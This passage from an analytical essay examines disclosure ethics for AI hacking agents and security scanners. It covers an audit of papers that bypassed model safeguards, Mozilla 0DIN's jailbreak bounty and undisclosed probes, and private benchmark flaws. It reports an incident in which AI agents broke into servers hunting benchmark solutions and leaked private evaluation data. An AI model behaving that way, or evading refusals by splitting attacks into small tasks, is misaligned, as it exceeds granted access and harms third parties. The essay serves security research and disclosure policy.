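Withholding a specialised agent also achieves less if general-purpose agents can do the same work. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) gave 104 web-hacking exercises to three ordinary coding assistants, all running GPT-5 with no special security features. The best, Codex, solved 70 exercises in each of two rounds and 81 in at least one, for about $28 a round. Adding instructions about security did not raise the score, but newer models raised it substantially.

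These exercises are easier than real intrusions because each is a single application that is certain to contain a flaw. Two earlier penetration-testing agents achieved almost nothing on Mai and colleagues' machines, where most services were often harmless. A specialised agent can therefore still give an attacker an advantage against harder targets. That advantage shrinks as general models improve, and a toolmaker can't prevent this by keeping an agent private.

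### An audit of 54 papers

These tools all come with some account of their ethics, and they may be better documented than most. Happe and Cito (2026) examined the field more systematically in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, asking whether researchers who build AI agents for breaking into systems only mention the danger of misuse or also do something about it.

Happe and Cito included papers that reported test results and whose main contribution was an agent in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, programs that only generate exploits, and agents that only solve hacking puzzles. A June 2026 search of the academic index Scopus returned 215 papers, of which 35 qualified. Many papers in this field appear only as preprints, so Happe and Cito also checked 186 papers that cite either of two early, influential papers, and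 found 19 more. The 54 papers date from 2023 to 2026.

They then scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report, a 2012 US government document on research ethics in computing, and from the current rules of six security conferences. For most points, they recorded whether the paper addressed the matter explicitly, partly or not at all. Happe did the scoring and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models scored the papers separately as a check, and the two researchers settled every disagreement. Five of the 54 papers they scored are by Happe, Cito and their collaborators.

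| What the papers report | Papers | Share of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to keep the experiment from causing damage | 49 | 91% |
| Recognition that others could misuse the agent | 31 | 57% |
| Release of the code or the attack prompts | 27 | 50% |
| Deliberate bypass of a model's safeguards | 9 | 17% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Discovery of new vulnerabilities, with disclosure to the vendor | 1 | 2% |
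| Telling the model's provider about a bypass | 0 | 0% |

Nearly all the researchers protected their own laboratories, usually by running the agent in an isolated environment or having a person approve its actions. These precautions do nothing once somebody else runs the agent. A countermeasure against misuse counted as concrete if the researchers disclosed a vulnerability or a bypass, restricted access for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. About four times as many papers recognised the danger of misuse as reported a concrete countermeasure. Of the 31 papers that recognised the danger, 24 reported no concrete countermeasure, and about half reported no countermeasure of any kind.

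The size of the gap depends on what counts as a countermeasure and as recognition of the danger. Counting general advice, such as hardening systems, raises the share of papers with a countermeasure from 15% to about a third. For the most generous case they could think of, Happe and Cito assumed that every author who said nothing about releasing code had withheld it for safety, and that everyone who protected a laboratory had understood the danger of misuse. On those assumptions, 70% of the papers had a countermeasure and 96% showed recognition.

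Researchers who published their code or prompts recognised the danger of misuse more often than those who didn't (70% of 27 papers, compared with 44% of the rest). Only four papers in each group included concrete countermeasures, and in the group that released nothing, the only such countermeasure was the decision to withhold. Just four papers in the whole set gave security as a reason for refusing or restricting access. The other 23 papers that released nothing didn't mention availability, so the researchers may have been cautious or may not have got round to publishing the code.

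Happe and Cito stress that they coded what the papers report, which may differ from what the researchers did. A researcher might have warned a company by email and not mentioned it in the paper. "Absent" in the audit therefore means that the paper doesn't report something, and Happe and Cito don't accuse anyone of misconduct.

### Why known attacks rarely trigger disclosure

Only one of the 54 papers, on an agent that hacks consumer robots, reported new vulnerabilities, and its authors told the vendors. Happe and Cito marked disclosure as not applicable for the other 53. One of those, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, tested agents on flaws that were already known but had not been described to the agents.

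Most of these agents would already comply with a ban on zero-days because they automate publicly known attacks, so their makers have nobody to notify under coordinated disclosure. The ban would prevent a few toolmakers from revealing a flaw before its vendor can fix it, but it would hardly affect the more common risk that someone downloads a working agent and uses it against a system whose owner hasn't installed last year's patches.

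Owners can, however, do something about known attacks. Happe and Cito note that general measures would help against most of these agents because the techniques are familiar. Installing updates protects against a tool that exploits only n-days, even though it doesn't qualify as concrete advice in the audit. The more generous figure of about a third is therefore probably fairer for such tools, but it still means that about two thirds of the papers don't offer even that advice.

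Nine papers described getting around the safeguards of the model inside the agent so that it would help with an attack, and none mentioned reporting this to the model's provider. For three other papers, researchers did contact providers, but about dangerous abilities they had observed rather than about a bypass. Three more papers used models chosen for their weaker safeguards. An agent can therefore exploit only old flaws in its targets while depending on a bypass unknown to the model's provider. Many of these bypasses are probably variations on familiar tricks, since the two early papers that Happe and Cito started from already used prompts to suppress refusals, but a provider could still use the exact wording to test its defences.

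TermiAgent, which is not in the audit, raises the same problem without any jailbreak. Mai and colleagues ran 1,150 tests with each model. GPT-5 refused 11 times and the other models never did, perhaps because TermiAgent divides an attack into small tasks that look innocent. Mai and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability in the models' safety training. Their ethics statement covers five groups the work might affect, including software vendors and malicious actors, but not the companies that make the models.

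Happe and Cito recommend that researchers report such bypasses to the provider, as they would report a software flaw to its vendor, and allow time for new safeguards before the method becomes widely known.

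## Why would a toolmaker include undisclosed attacks?

Developers train their models against published attacks, so a scanner limited to those attacks can give falsely reassuring results. This is one reason some people work with undisclosed attacks instead. Mozilla sells early access to them, one group of researchers keeps some for testing AI agents, and a pseudonymous hacker gave more than thirty to anyone who wanted them.

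### Mozilla's early-access probes

0DIN (0Day Investigative Network), Mozilla's AI security team, buys new attacks on AI models and applications from outside researchers. Its bounty terms, last updated in October 2026, require an attack to be original, unpublished and effective against the latest generation of a model, and offer up to $15,000. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists most jailbreaks at $500 to $1,000 and reserves the top payment for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

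Figueroa (2025), in *ODIN Product Launch*, announced two products based on these purchases. One is a threat feed of attack reports for subscribers. Users on the free plan can see general information about each report and download packs of probes, but only paying subscribers get the library of sample prompts and replies. The other is a scanner, built on garak, that turns the findings into probes. Mozilla made the scanner open source in March 2026. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the free version came with 179 community probes and six from the bounty programme, while customers of the managed version get nearly 500 probes for attacks that 0DIN has not yet disclosed. 0DIN promises that new techniques will appear in a customer's scanner before they appear in the news.

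A good argument for including undisclosed attacks is that companies need to know about them to defend themselves. A company that builds a customer-service assistant on someone else's model can't repair the model, but it can filter what the assistant reads, limit what it may do, or switch to a model that resists the attack. To choose among these, it has to know that the attack works. Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, it learns of the attack at the same time as the public, even though its customers' data may be at risk. McBride and Hall (2026) write in *Free AI Model Security Scans* that by the time a vulnerability makes headlines, "you're already exposed". 0DIN adds that attackers are often already trying the techniques in its undisclosed probes. If so, an embargo mostly keeps defenders ignorant. But much of the argument depends on how often this happens, and 0DIN gives no figures.

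The bounty terms set out who learns of an attack, and in what order:

1. The researcher sends 0DIN a summary and then a full report, which 0DIN tries to confirm within two weeks.
2. If 0DIN wants the attack, the two sides sign an agreement, and 0DIN pays within 30 days.
3. 0DIN then tries to contact the vendor and offers an overview of the flaw.
4. A vendor that responds can ask for the full report.
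5. 0DIN eventually publishes the details. Until then, the researcher must keep them confidential.

0DIN gives vendors up to 120 days before it publishes a flaw in an application. If three attempts over two weeks fail to reach the vendor, it publishes within 30 days. Flaws in models have no deadline, and 0DIN publishes them once it decides, at its sole discretion, that they no longer materially affect mainstream models. In March it had described a single 120-day timeline, with the first 119 days confidential, without distinguishing models from applications.

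0DIN learns of the flaw first and the vendor normally learns second, but paying customers can get a working test while the flaw is still secret. The March offer gave invited small businesses the 150 oldest undisclosed attacks and larger ones the 300 oldest. Starting with the oldest gives vendors a head start, although the terms set no minimum length for it. A vendor that never answers 0DIN's emails might have no details when customers begin testing.

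Under a 120-day limit, choosing the oldest undisclosed attacks means choosing those closest to publication. If 0DIN has no deadline and waits for model flaws to be fixed, it means choosing those that vendors have failed to fix, which are the most useful for a customer to test and for a criminal to steal.

0DIN also promised to give the public "exclusive" probes from time to time, but the six in the free scanner use attacks that are already disclosed. 0DIN's *Featured Vulnerabilities* links each one to a public report. Mozilla writes that the attacks worked against real systems "before we closed the loop", which implies that vendors had dealt with them, though it doesn't name the fixes. Each probe has 34 variants, and a vendor that blocked the original wording may not have blocked them all. The free scanner thus seems to keep to known attacks, and the paid version is the main one that departs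 from the rule. A possible exception is a set of "19 bonus 0-days" that 0DIN advertised for its launch week without saying whether vendors had fixed them.

The obvious objection to 0DIN is that every additional recipient can leak the attacks. A probe has to send its attack to the customer's system, where the customer can record it. The scanner can also have flaws. CVEFeed's *0DIN SCANNER* lists a critical one from May 2026, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. CVEFeed records no attacks that used the flaw, but a store of several hundred working jailbreaks would be a valuable target.

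Customers pay for attacks that are still secret, and 0DIN alone decides when to publish model flaws. It therefore also has a financial reason to delay. This doesn't prove that it does so, but a fixed deadline would remove the suspicion.

Customers can sometimes get protection without getting the attack. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme for outside researchers, allows vendors 120 days to patch a flaw and gives its parent company's customers filters against it in the meantime. This works less well for language models, because a filter that catches one wording of a jailbreak may miss another. A company with a chatbot therefore has a better reason to want the attack itself than a company with an ordinary web server, which may only need the filter.

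### Private flaws for testing agents

People who measure the abilities of AI agents use undisclosed flaws to keep models from scoring well from memory. Descriptions of a public vulnerability, exploits for it and fixes may be in a model's training data or easy to find online. Dingeto and Leeney avoid the same problem by withholding their scenarios. Accurate scores matter because AI companies increasingly use security benchmarks when deciding whether to release a model.

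In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) built five non-public test environments. Four contained flaws that the researchers had investigated, and the fifth was a protocol variant they constructed. They had privately reported some of the flaws, but the vendors had not yet patched them, so no advisory or fix for those was public when the agents ran.

The researchers asked agents to exploit and repair the same underlying flaws, with three hours for each task. Some runs included hints about where in the code to look. Programs written by the researchers, rather than another language model, graded the work from 0 to 1 with partial credit, and a repair also had to keep the software working. Seven agent systems produced 68 complete comparisons between attack and repair.

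| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Attack scores were higher than repair scores in three environments and lower in two. The choice of model mattered as much as the environment. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.600 for attack and 0.217 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.133 for attack and 0.233 for repair. Four of the seven systems did better at attack than at repair.

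For comparison, Heldt and colleagues gave three systems 209 vulnerabilities that were already public. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it exploited, 175 compared with 161, but that difference could be due to chance.

The study can't show that agents do well on public flaws because they remember them. The public and private tests used different models, tasks and scoring, and the private flaws may have been harder. The training data may also have contained something relevant to the private flaws, even without a published solution. The comparison shows why somebody might want private tests, but it doesn't measure how much memory inflates scores on the public ones.

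Another result makes a stronger case for keeping some attacks hidden. After an agent had blocked the original exploit, the researchers tried others against the same code. At least one succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. Some of those intervals fell in the middle of a repair, and many came from the same sessions, so the figure isn't a failure rate for finished patches. Still, an agent that is shown one attack can block it without fixing the flaw, and would then pass a test that uses only that attack.

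The researchers also chose software they knew well, so the five environments are not a representative sample of software in general. Attack and repair have different standards for success, so a higher repair score doesn't show that defenders have the advantage. In a separate experiment with GPT-6 Sol, repair led attack by 0.067 over 15 pairs of runs, but attack led by 0.167 when environment A was excluded.

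Heldt and colleagues used undisclosed flaws but did not distribute them, and they told the vendors about the real ones. They published anonymised scores and the scripts that calculate the results, but withheld the names of the programs, the exploits, the patches and the agents' logs. They also replaced the types of weakness with labels such as "Group 1". Other researchers can ask for controlled access. Learning from the paper that agents can exploit some flaws in unnamed software doesn't help an attacker much. The drawback is that outsiders need permission to repeat the experiment, although they can recompute the tables without it.

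Keeping a flaw for testing still carries some risk. The models ran on their providers' servers, so material about unpatched flaws left the researchers' own machines. An agent may also spread what it is given. Heldt and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, were looking for benchmark solutions when they broke into servers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. The agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

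A private test also stays private only until the vendor publishes a fix, so testers need a steady supply of new flaws. Like 0DIN, they may come to prefer slow disclosure.

### The Exploitarium release

In late June 2026 a pseudonymous researcher called bikini posted a collection of exploits on GitHub under the name Exploitarium. Within days it grew from about 15 exploits to more than 30, targeting software such as the VLC media player, the file archiver 7-Zip and the programming language PHP. Bikini confirmed to Infosecurity Magazine that none of the maintainers had received a warning. Bikini invited readers to report the flaws themselves and take the credit.

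Bikini found the flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program random or malformed input until something breaks. Bikini used an OpenAI model to automate the process, then checked the results and wrote most of the exploits by hand. Bikini said the most advanced models add little for someone with a good set-up.

The stated reasons were mostly about teaching. Bikini told Infosecurity Magazine that working exploits for current software are the best way to draw people into security, because descriptions of old flaws are duller and a beginner who wants to try one must first find and install an outdated version of the program. Bikini also argued that publication speeds up patching and so limits attackers who may already know of the flaws, and concluded that open disclosure is better for everyone "in 99% of circumstances".

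Cimpanu (2026), in *Researcher drops giant cache of zero-day exploits*, suggests a more practical motive for releases of this kind. AI tools produce more findings than a researcher can easily report, and each report may mean months of waiting for an answer. The complaint is fair, since coordinated disclosure assumes that the finder has time for every vendor. But the security company VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that it coordinates disclosure free of charge, so bikini could have passed on the findings without writing to each project.

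Within about a week of publication, several projects were working on patches and 12 of the findings had CVE identifiers. The analyst Ethan Andrews wrote 44 detection rules companies could use to look for attacks. But LevelBlue's *Exploitarium* (2026), a security company's review of the archive, found that most entries had no patch when they appeared. The entries varied in quality, and some security professionals dismissed a number of them as low-impact products of automated fuzzing. Maintainers and users had to work out which ones mattered while attackers could read the same files.

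The most serious entry was for an already disclosed flaw, not a zero-day, in libssh2, a component that many programs use to connect securely to other machines. According to The Hacker News (2026), another researcher, Tristan Madani, had reported the flaw, the maintainers added a fix to the source code on 12 June, and VulnCheck published the CVE record on 17 June. When the exploit appeared in Exploitarium on about 23 June, users were still vulnerable because the maintainers had not yet released a version with the fix.

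The evidence that criminals used the archive is weak. Andrews said that attackers were exploiting the libssh2 flaw, but LevelBlue described such claims as unverified, and The Hacker News knew of no attacks. In CIRCL's *CVE-2026-55200* (2026), a copy of the public record from November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA still lists a demonstration exploit and no active attacks. But CISA last revised its entry on 1 July, so the listing is weak evidence about the months since.

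SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* relayed a report that attackers were using two of the released flaws, including one in Gitea, a program for hosting code. The Gitea claim seems to be mistaken, because LevelBlue's inventory of the archive contains a different Gitea flaw. The flaw that attackers used had a patch on 21 June, according to Cyber Daily's *Weeks after being addressed, hackers are targeting a critical Gitea vulnerability* (2026), and SecurityWeek reports that exploitation began 13 days after the flaw was publicly disclosed. The attackers were therefore using an n-day, and they probably did not get it from Exploitarium.

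The case against the release therefore has to rest on how little bikini would have lost by waiting, rather than on proven attacks. A lesson works almost as well a day after the patch, when many computers still run the vulnerable version and a student can install it without much trouble. Bikini wanted exploits that work on current software, but working on current software also makes them useful to criminals. Bikini answered "Of course not" when asked whether a warning against misuse would deter anyone.

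The argument about faster patching is better, since some maintainers did start work within days. Yet Project Zero gets nearly all the flaws it reports fixed within 90 days by setting a deadline, without revealing them to attackers in the meantime. Small open-source projects may be slower than the large companies Project Zero often deals with, but that is a reason to set a deadline and publish when it passes, rather than to give them no time at all.

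The archive is also not an ideal place to learn. LevelBlue notes that the archive began to accept exploits from other contributors with only informal review, so a beginner who downloads and runs them is trusting code from strangers.

### Who gets the attack

An undisclosed attack can do very different amounts of good and harm depending on who receives it.

| Recipient | What they can do with the attack | Main danger | Example |
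|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Repair the flaw for everyone | It may do nothing | Heldt and colleagues' private reports |
| Paying customers | Test and protect their own systems | Leaks, and a seller who profits from secrecy | 0DIN's undisclosed probes |
| Vetted testers | Measure what AI agents can do | Leaks, and results that outsiders can't repeat | Heldt and colleagues' controlled access |
| Everyone | Learn from it, detect it, repair it or use it | Attacks before a fix exists | Exploitarium |

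Only the vendor can fix the flaw for all users, so it has the strongest claim to hear about it first. Once the vendor knows, giving the attack to a few others adds some risk of a leak but may protect them or teach them something. If the vendor doesn't know, those others have an attack that works against every user of the product, and nobody is working on a fix. VulnDisco's customers were in this position in 2010. 0DIN's customers are usually in a better position because 0DIN tries to notify the vendor, but if the notice fails, they may be testing with a zero-day in the strict sense.

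Toolmakers can also choose what to give customers. A customer might receive a filter, a score or the full attack, and a tester might run an agent on the researchers' machines without seeing the exploit. 0DIN could report only success rates and leave out the prompts. This would stop a careless customer from forwarding the prompts, but a determined one could still find them in the logs of the system under test.

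## Does publishing attacks help attackers or defenders more?

Publishing an attack can help owners find and repair weak systems, but it can also help criminals break into the systems that nobody repairs. It reduces harm only if the repairs prevent more break-ins than the publicity causes. For that to happen, many more owners have to respond when the attack is new than when it is already public, and a short calculation shows how many and why.

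### A small model of a release

Suppose a toolmaker is deciding whether to release a tool that contains a particular attack. Without the release, attackers break into each vulnerable system with probability a0 over the next year. With it, they break into each system that is still vulnerable with probability a1, which is usually higher because the tool makes the attack easier. A share d of the owners fix their systems because of the release. The average risk per system is then a0 without the release and (1 − d) × a1 with it, so total harm falls only if

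(1 − d) × a1 < a0

which is the same as saying that d must be greater than 1 − a0/a1.

In the first of two invented cases, the attack is already public. Attackers can look it up, so a0 is 0.10, and the tool raises the risk only slightly, to an a1 of 0.12. d therefore has to be above 1 − 0.10/0.12, or about 17%. In the second case, the attack is a zero-day that hardly anyone knows of, so a0 is only 0.01. The tool raises the risk to an a1 of 0.10, so d has to be above 90%. For 1,000 vulnerable systems, the expected numbers of break-ins are as follows.

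| Owners who respond | Known attack | Zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 100 | 10 |
| 0% | 120 | 100 |
| 10% | 108 | 90 |
| 20% | 96 | 80 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 |
| 95% | 6 | 5 |

No fix exists for the zero-day on the day of release. Owners can only switch the system off, disconnect it or find a workaround, and it seems unlikely that nine in ten would do that with software they depend on.

Releasing the known attack isn't certain to help either. Owners who follow security news have probably fixed the flaw already, so the rest are those who missed or ignored the earlier warnings. A scanner may persuade some of them to act by showing that their own system is open to attack. But if only 5% respond, break-ins still rise from 100 to 114. The known-attacks-only rule doesn't ensure a benefit, but it does limit the damage. If nobody responds, releasing the known attack leads to 20 extra break-ins,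 compared with 90 for the zero-day.

The model does not account for timing within the year, although attackers may need days to act and owners months. It gives every break-in the same weight. It assumes that a1 and d are independent, but attackers may well lose interest in a flaw that most owners have fixed. It also leaves out effects beyond the one flaw. Vendors may write safer software if they expect exposure, and researchers may develop defences against a whole class of attacks. Over several years, such effects could outweigh a bad first year, but nobody can include them in the formula with confidence.

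Another simplification is to assume that the toolmaker can only publish or stay silent. Someone who has found a zero-day can also tell the vendor and wait. If 95% of the systems are updated before the details come out, attackers break into about five systems in 1,000, compared with ten if the finder says nothing and the flaw stays unpatched. These figures exclude any break-ins during the wait, but they show why it matters so much that updates come before publication.

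### When published research favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, discuss what determines these quantities in practice. They were writing about AI research in general. In 2019 OpenAI had held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security. Critics also drew on software security, arguing that defenders need access to whatever attackers might build. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether arguments about software flaws apply outside software.

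They don't use the formula above, but their factors fit into it. For attackers, they first ask about "counterfactual possession", or whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from each other. If so, a0 is already close to a1. They then ask whether attackers can understand and apply what they read. For defenders, they ask how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it, which together largely determine d.

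Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Ready exploit code widens this zone to include people with very little skill. Packaging old exploits, as TermiAgent's makers did, can therefore help attackers without giving them any new information. In the invented case, the tool raises the risk from a known attack by a fifth. If good packaging doubled the risk instead, half of the owners would have to respond before the release did any good.

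Shevlane and Dafoe think that publishing software flaws often favours defence. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it easily. Attackers are also quite likely to find such flaws themselves, because there is a constant supply and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery. But they add that this argument applies at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. It therefore supports coordinated disclosure and does little to justify shipping a zero-day.

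Their counterexample is from 2003, when a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand, building by building. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. He had followed normal practice in computer security, but had applied it to a system that its owners couldn't easily update.

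Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection may not help much either. In tests of Grover, a generator of fake news articles, the articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was retrained on many of them.

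This conclusion doesn't transfer directly to AI security tools. A scanner that attacks a chatbot exposes a weakness in a product, which the vendor can at least try to fix. But the test still applies. When garak's makers argue that release will favour defenders in the long run, they assume that defenders can find effective solutions and deploy them.

Shevlane and Dafoe also make an argument that counts against the known-attacks-only rule. Toolmakers who follow the rule can argue that their release adds little to what is already public. Researchers often defend publication similarly, saying that another group will soon publish the same thing or that their own work adds little to the literature. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set these considerations aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. One repackaged exploit hardly matters, but if every toolmaker packages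 known attacks, an unskilled attacker will have ready-made attacks against most unpatched software.

A toolmaker could reply that leaving a published attack out of a tool won't make the attack secret again. This argument is good for a scanner that contains the same prompts as a published paper, but weaker for a tool that turns badly documented code into something anyone can run.

### Measurements from before AI

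Economists began to measure the effects of disclosure in the 2000s, soon after the dispute between Culp and Schneier. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* combines records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, and finds that disclosure speeds up patches. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* uses a mathematical model in which a social planner sets how long a vendor has before publication, and the length of that period affects the speed and quality of the patch. According to *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), this line of work concluded that neither secrecy nor instant publication is best. A planner does better by shortening the period to make vendors release patches sooner.

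Arora and his two colleagues then turned to the attackers, whom most earlier work had left out. Their model is a more detailed version of the one above. The total number of attacks is

N × m × κ × F

where N is the number of attackers, m is the share of them who know of the flaw, κ is the number of attacks each can launch, and F is the share of attackers for whom the expected gain exceeds the cost of getting an exploit. Publication raises m at once. It may also make exploits cheaper, which raises F. But as owners protect themselves, an attack is less likely to succeed, and F falls again. The theory doesn't settle which effect wins, so they looked for data.

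The researchers used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks on them are fairly easy to recognise. They had recordings of all network traffic from nine periods of five to seven days each between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public catalogue and matched the traffic against published signatures for attacks on each one. At any given time, a vulnerability could be secret, published without a patch, or published with a patch.

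Only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities attracted attacks. Observing each vulnerability over nine periods gave 2,952 observations, and 153 of them included attacks. In 37 of those 153, the vulnerability was still secret, which supports Schneier's point that attackers sometimes know of a flaw before the public does.

Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of each change of status in several ways and got conflicting results. Two sets of their estimates follow, in attacks per host per day.

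| Change | Comparison of averages | Regression with a separate baseline for each vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret vulnerability without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Patching a published vulnerability | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Publishing and patching a secret vulnerability together | +0.25 | +0.28 |

In both columns, publication increases attacks. To compare averages, the researchers took the change in attacks on published vulnerabilities from one period to the next and subtracted the change for vulnerabilities that were still secret. The result, 0.74, is less reliable than it looks because it depends entirely on the first three of the eight intervals, when attack counts varied widely. In the other five, the average difference was slightly below zero.

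The columns give conflicting results on whether a patch for a published flaw reduces attacks. A third analysis, which also accounted for elapsed time, suggested that such a patch prevents about 31 attacks per host per day. That figure is hard to believe, since the published vulnerabilities in the sample drew an average of only 0.45 attacks per host per day, but it is more plausible that a patch reduces attacks by some amount. In the same analysis, attacks jumped when a vulnerability became public and declined later, and a patch for a previously secret flaw also caused a jump.

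Arora and colleagues found that the first attack came 40 days after disclosure on average when a vulnerability became public without a patch, but after only 16 days when a patch came out at the same time. They conclude that patches give attackers new information that helps them develop tools. This problem has become more serious now that AI models have built exploits from patches within hours in demonstrations.

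The study counted attempted attacks on decoys, so it can't show how many real systems attackers broke into. It provides some evidence about the difference between a0 and a1 in the small model, but none about d. Honeypots also miss attacks on chosen targets, because a decoy has no data worth stealing. Attacks continued after patches came out, from which the researchers infer that owners were slow to install them.

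A later study, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, analyses real security alerts from 960 clients of an American security firm. When a flaw became public immediately, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more of the clients, but the total volume of attacks was slightly lower. Speed, reach and volume therefore need to be considered separately, because a quick burst of attacks may do more or less damage than a slow campaign, depending on when owners patch their systems.

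Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on flaws made public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws handled through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. The effect was greater when people reported more vulnerabilities overall. Perhaps published details save attackers more work when they have many flaws to choose from. If that explanation is right, full disclosure would be particularly harmful in 2026, when people are reporting vulnerabilities in record numbers.

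Attackers exploit some flaws before anyone publishes them. In a 2012 study, Bilge and Dumitraş found that zero-day attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, according to Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*. Keeping quiet about such a flaw leaves the vendor unaware of it while some attackers exploit it for most of a year. But the average covers only flaws that attackers found and used, so we can't tell from it how many others they would never have noticed if nobody had published them.

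On the whole, the older studies favour warning the vendor first and then publishing. They are less useful for judging the most common kind of AI security tool, because none of them measured what happens when someone releases a convenient tool for a flaw that is already public. They compared publication with secrecy, or one way of making the first announcement with another.

### The record in 2026

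The most complete recent figures come from Lbath and colleagues, who looked for signs that AI has changed the time between the stages of a vulnerability's life. They examined 304,028 CVE records published since 2018. Their data on attacks came from CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which the agency updates once it has reliable evidence of an attack. They searched for exploit code in the public archive Exploit-DB, Metasploit, and collections on GitHub. They also sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which publishes the date of each report and release.

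The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but vendors and attackers were about as quick as before.

| Measure | Earlier years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 (in 2025) | 89,749 |
| Median time from CVE record to listed attack | 2 to 5 days in each year from 2022 | Within the same range |
| Listed on or before the day of the CVE record | 24 to 30% in each year from 2022 | Within the same range |
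| Median time from CVE record to first public exploit code | 1 to 2 days (2020 to 2025) | 5 days |
| Median time from private report to fix, Zero Day Initiative | 96 to 119 days in each year from 2016 | Within the same range |

The attack figures cover only vulnerabilities that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record's publication. Without a limit like this, recent flaws would seem to be attacked sooner than old ones, because the slow cases would not have had time to appear. For the same reason, the 2026 figures stop with records published in mid-July.

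Between 24 and 30% of these vulnerabilities were in CISA's catalogue by the day their CVE record appeared. The record can't have prompted those attacks, and owners would have benefited from hearing sooner. The other 70 to 76% were listed afterwards. This could be because publication helps attackers or because CISA needs time to collect evidence of attacks that began earlier, and the catalogue doesn't show which.

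Public exploit code appeared a little later in 2026 than in previous years. Its timing would be the most direct sign of what toolmakers and other publishers of exploits are doing. The median delay for exploit code is now at the upper end of the range for listed attacks, which suggests that many attackers don't wait for someone to publish an exploit. The comparison is rough because the two medians come from different sets of vulnerabilities.

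Other measures give different impressions. The security firm Mandiant tracks the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack, which fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. For 2025, Mandiant estimates −7 days, meaning the first attack came a week before the patch on average. Lbath and colleagues point out that most of this fall happened before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software. The security company VulnCheck finds no change in the share of flaws that attackers exploit on or before the day of disclosure. A few extreme cases, such as a zero-day that attackers used for a year, can also shift a mean far more than a median.

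Lbath and colleagues suggest two explanations for the stable medians. Defenders may have handled more findings, and more severe ones, without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI systems at scale or may be using them in ways that the catalogues don't capture. The records can't show which explanation is right. They also can't show whether total harm has risen, because the median delay can stay the same while the number of attacks doubles.

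The study is more informative about how owners respond, which is d in the small model. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable hosts in which silent updates reached half the machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual ones. In companies, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Verizon reports that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Patching may also not be enough, since about 7% of 4,080 security fixes in one study failed to remove the flaw completely.

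These figures make it very unlikely that releasing a zero-day would reduce harm in a case like the invented example. Even if the vendor had a patch on the first day, a company would often need half a year to reach the 90% that the model requires, and the listed attacks typically come within a week. The 17% needed for a known attack is achievable, because many owners eventually install updates. But these are rates for patches in general, and most of those owners would have updated without a new security tool. Nobody seems to have measured how many owners fix a known flaw because a tool found it, and the benefit of a tool with only known attacks depends largely on that number.

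Whether a vulnerability gets patched depends partly on how it is reported. Maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of the vulnerabilities that careful programmes selected and sent to them, but only 5 to 26% of those that arrived in bulk. The programmes also differ in their targets and report quality, so delivery method may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone who runs an AI tool over hundreds of projects and publishes every flaw after a fixed delay can't assume that most will have patches by then.

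### Attackers who use public AI tools

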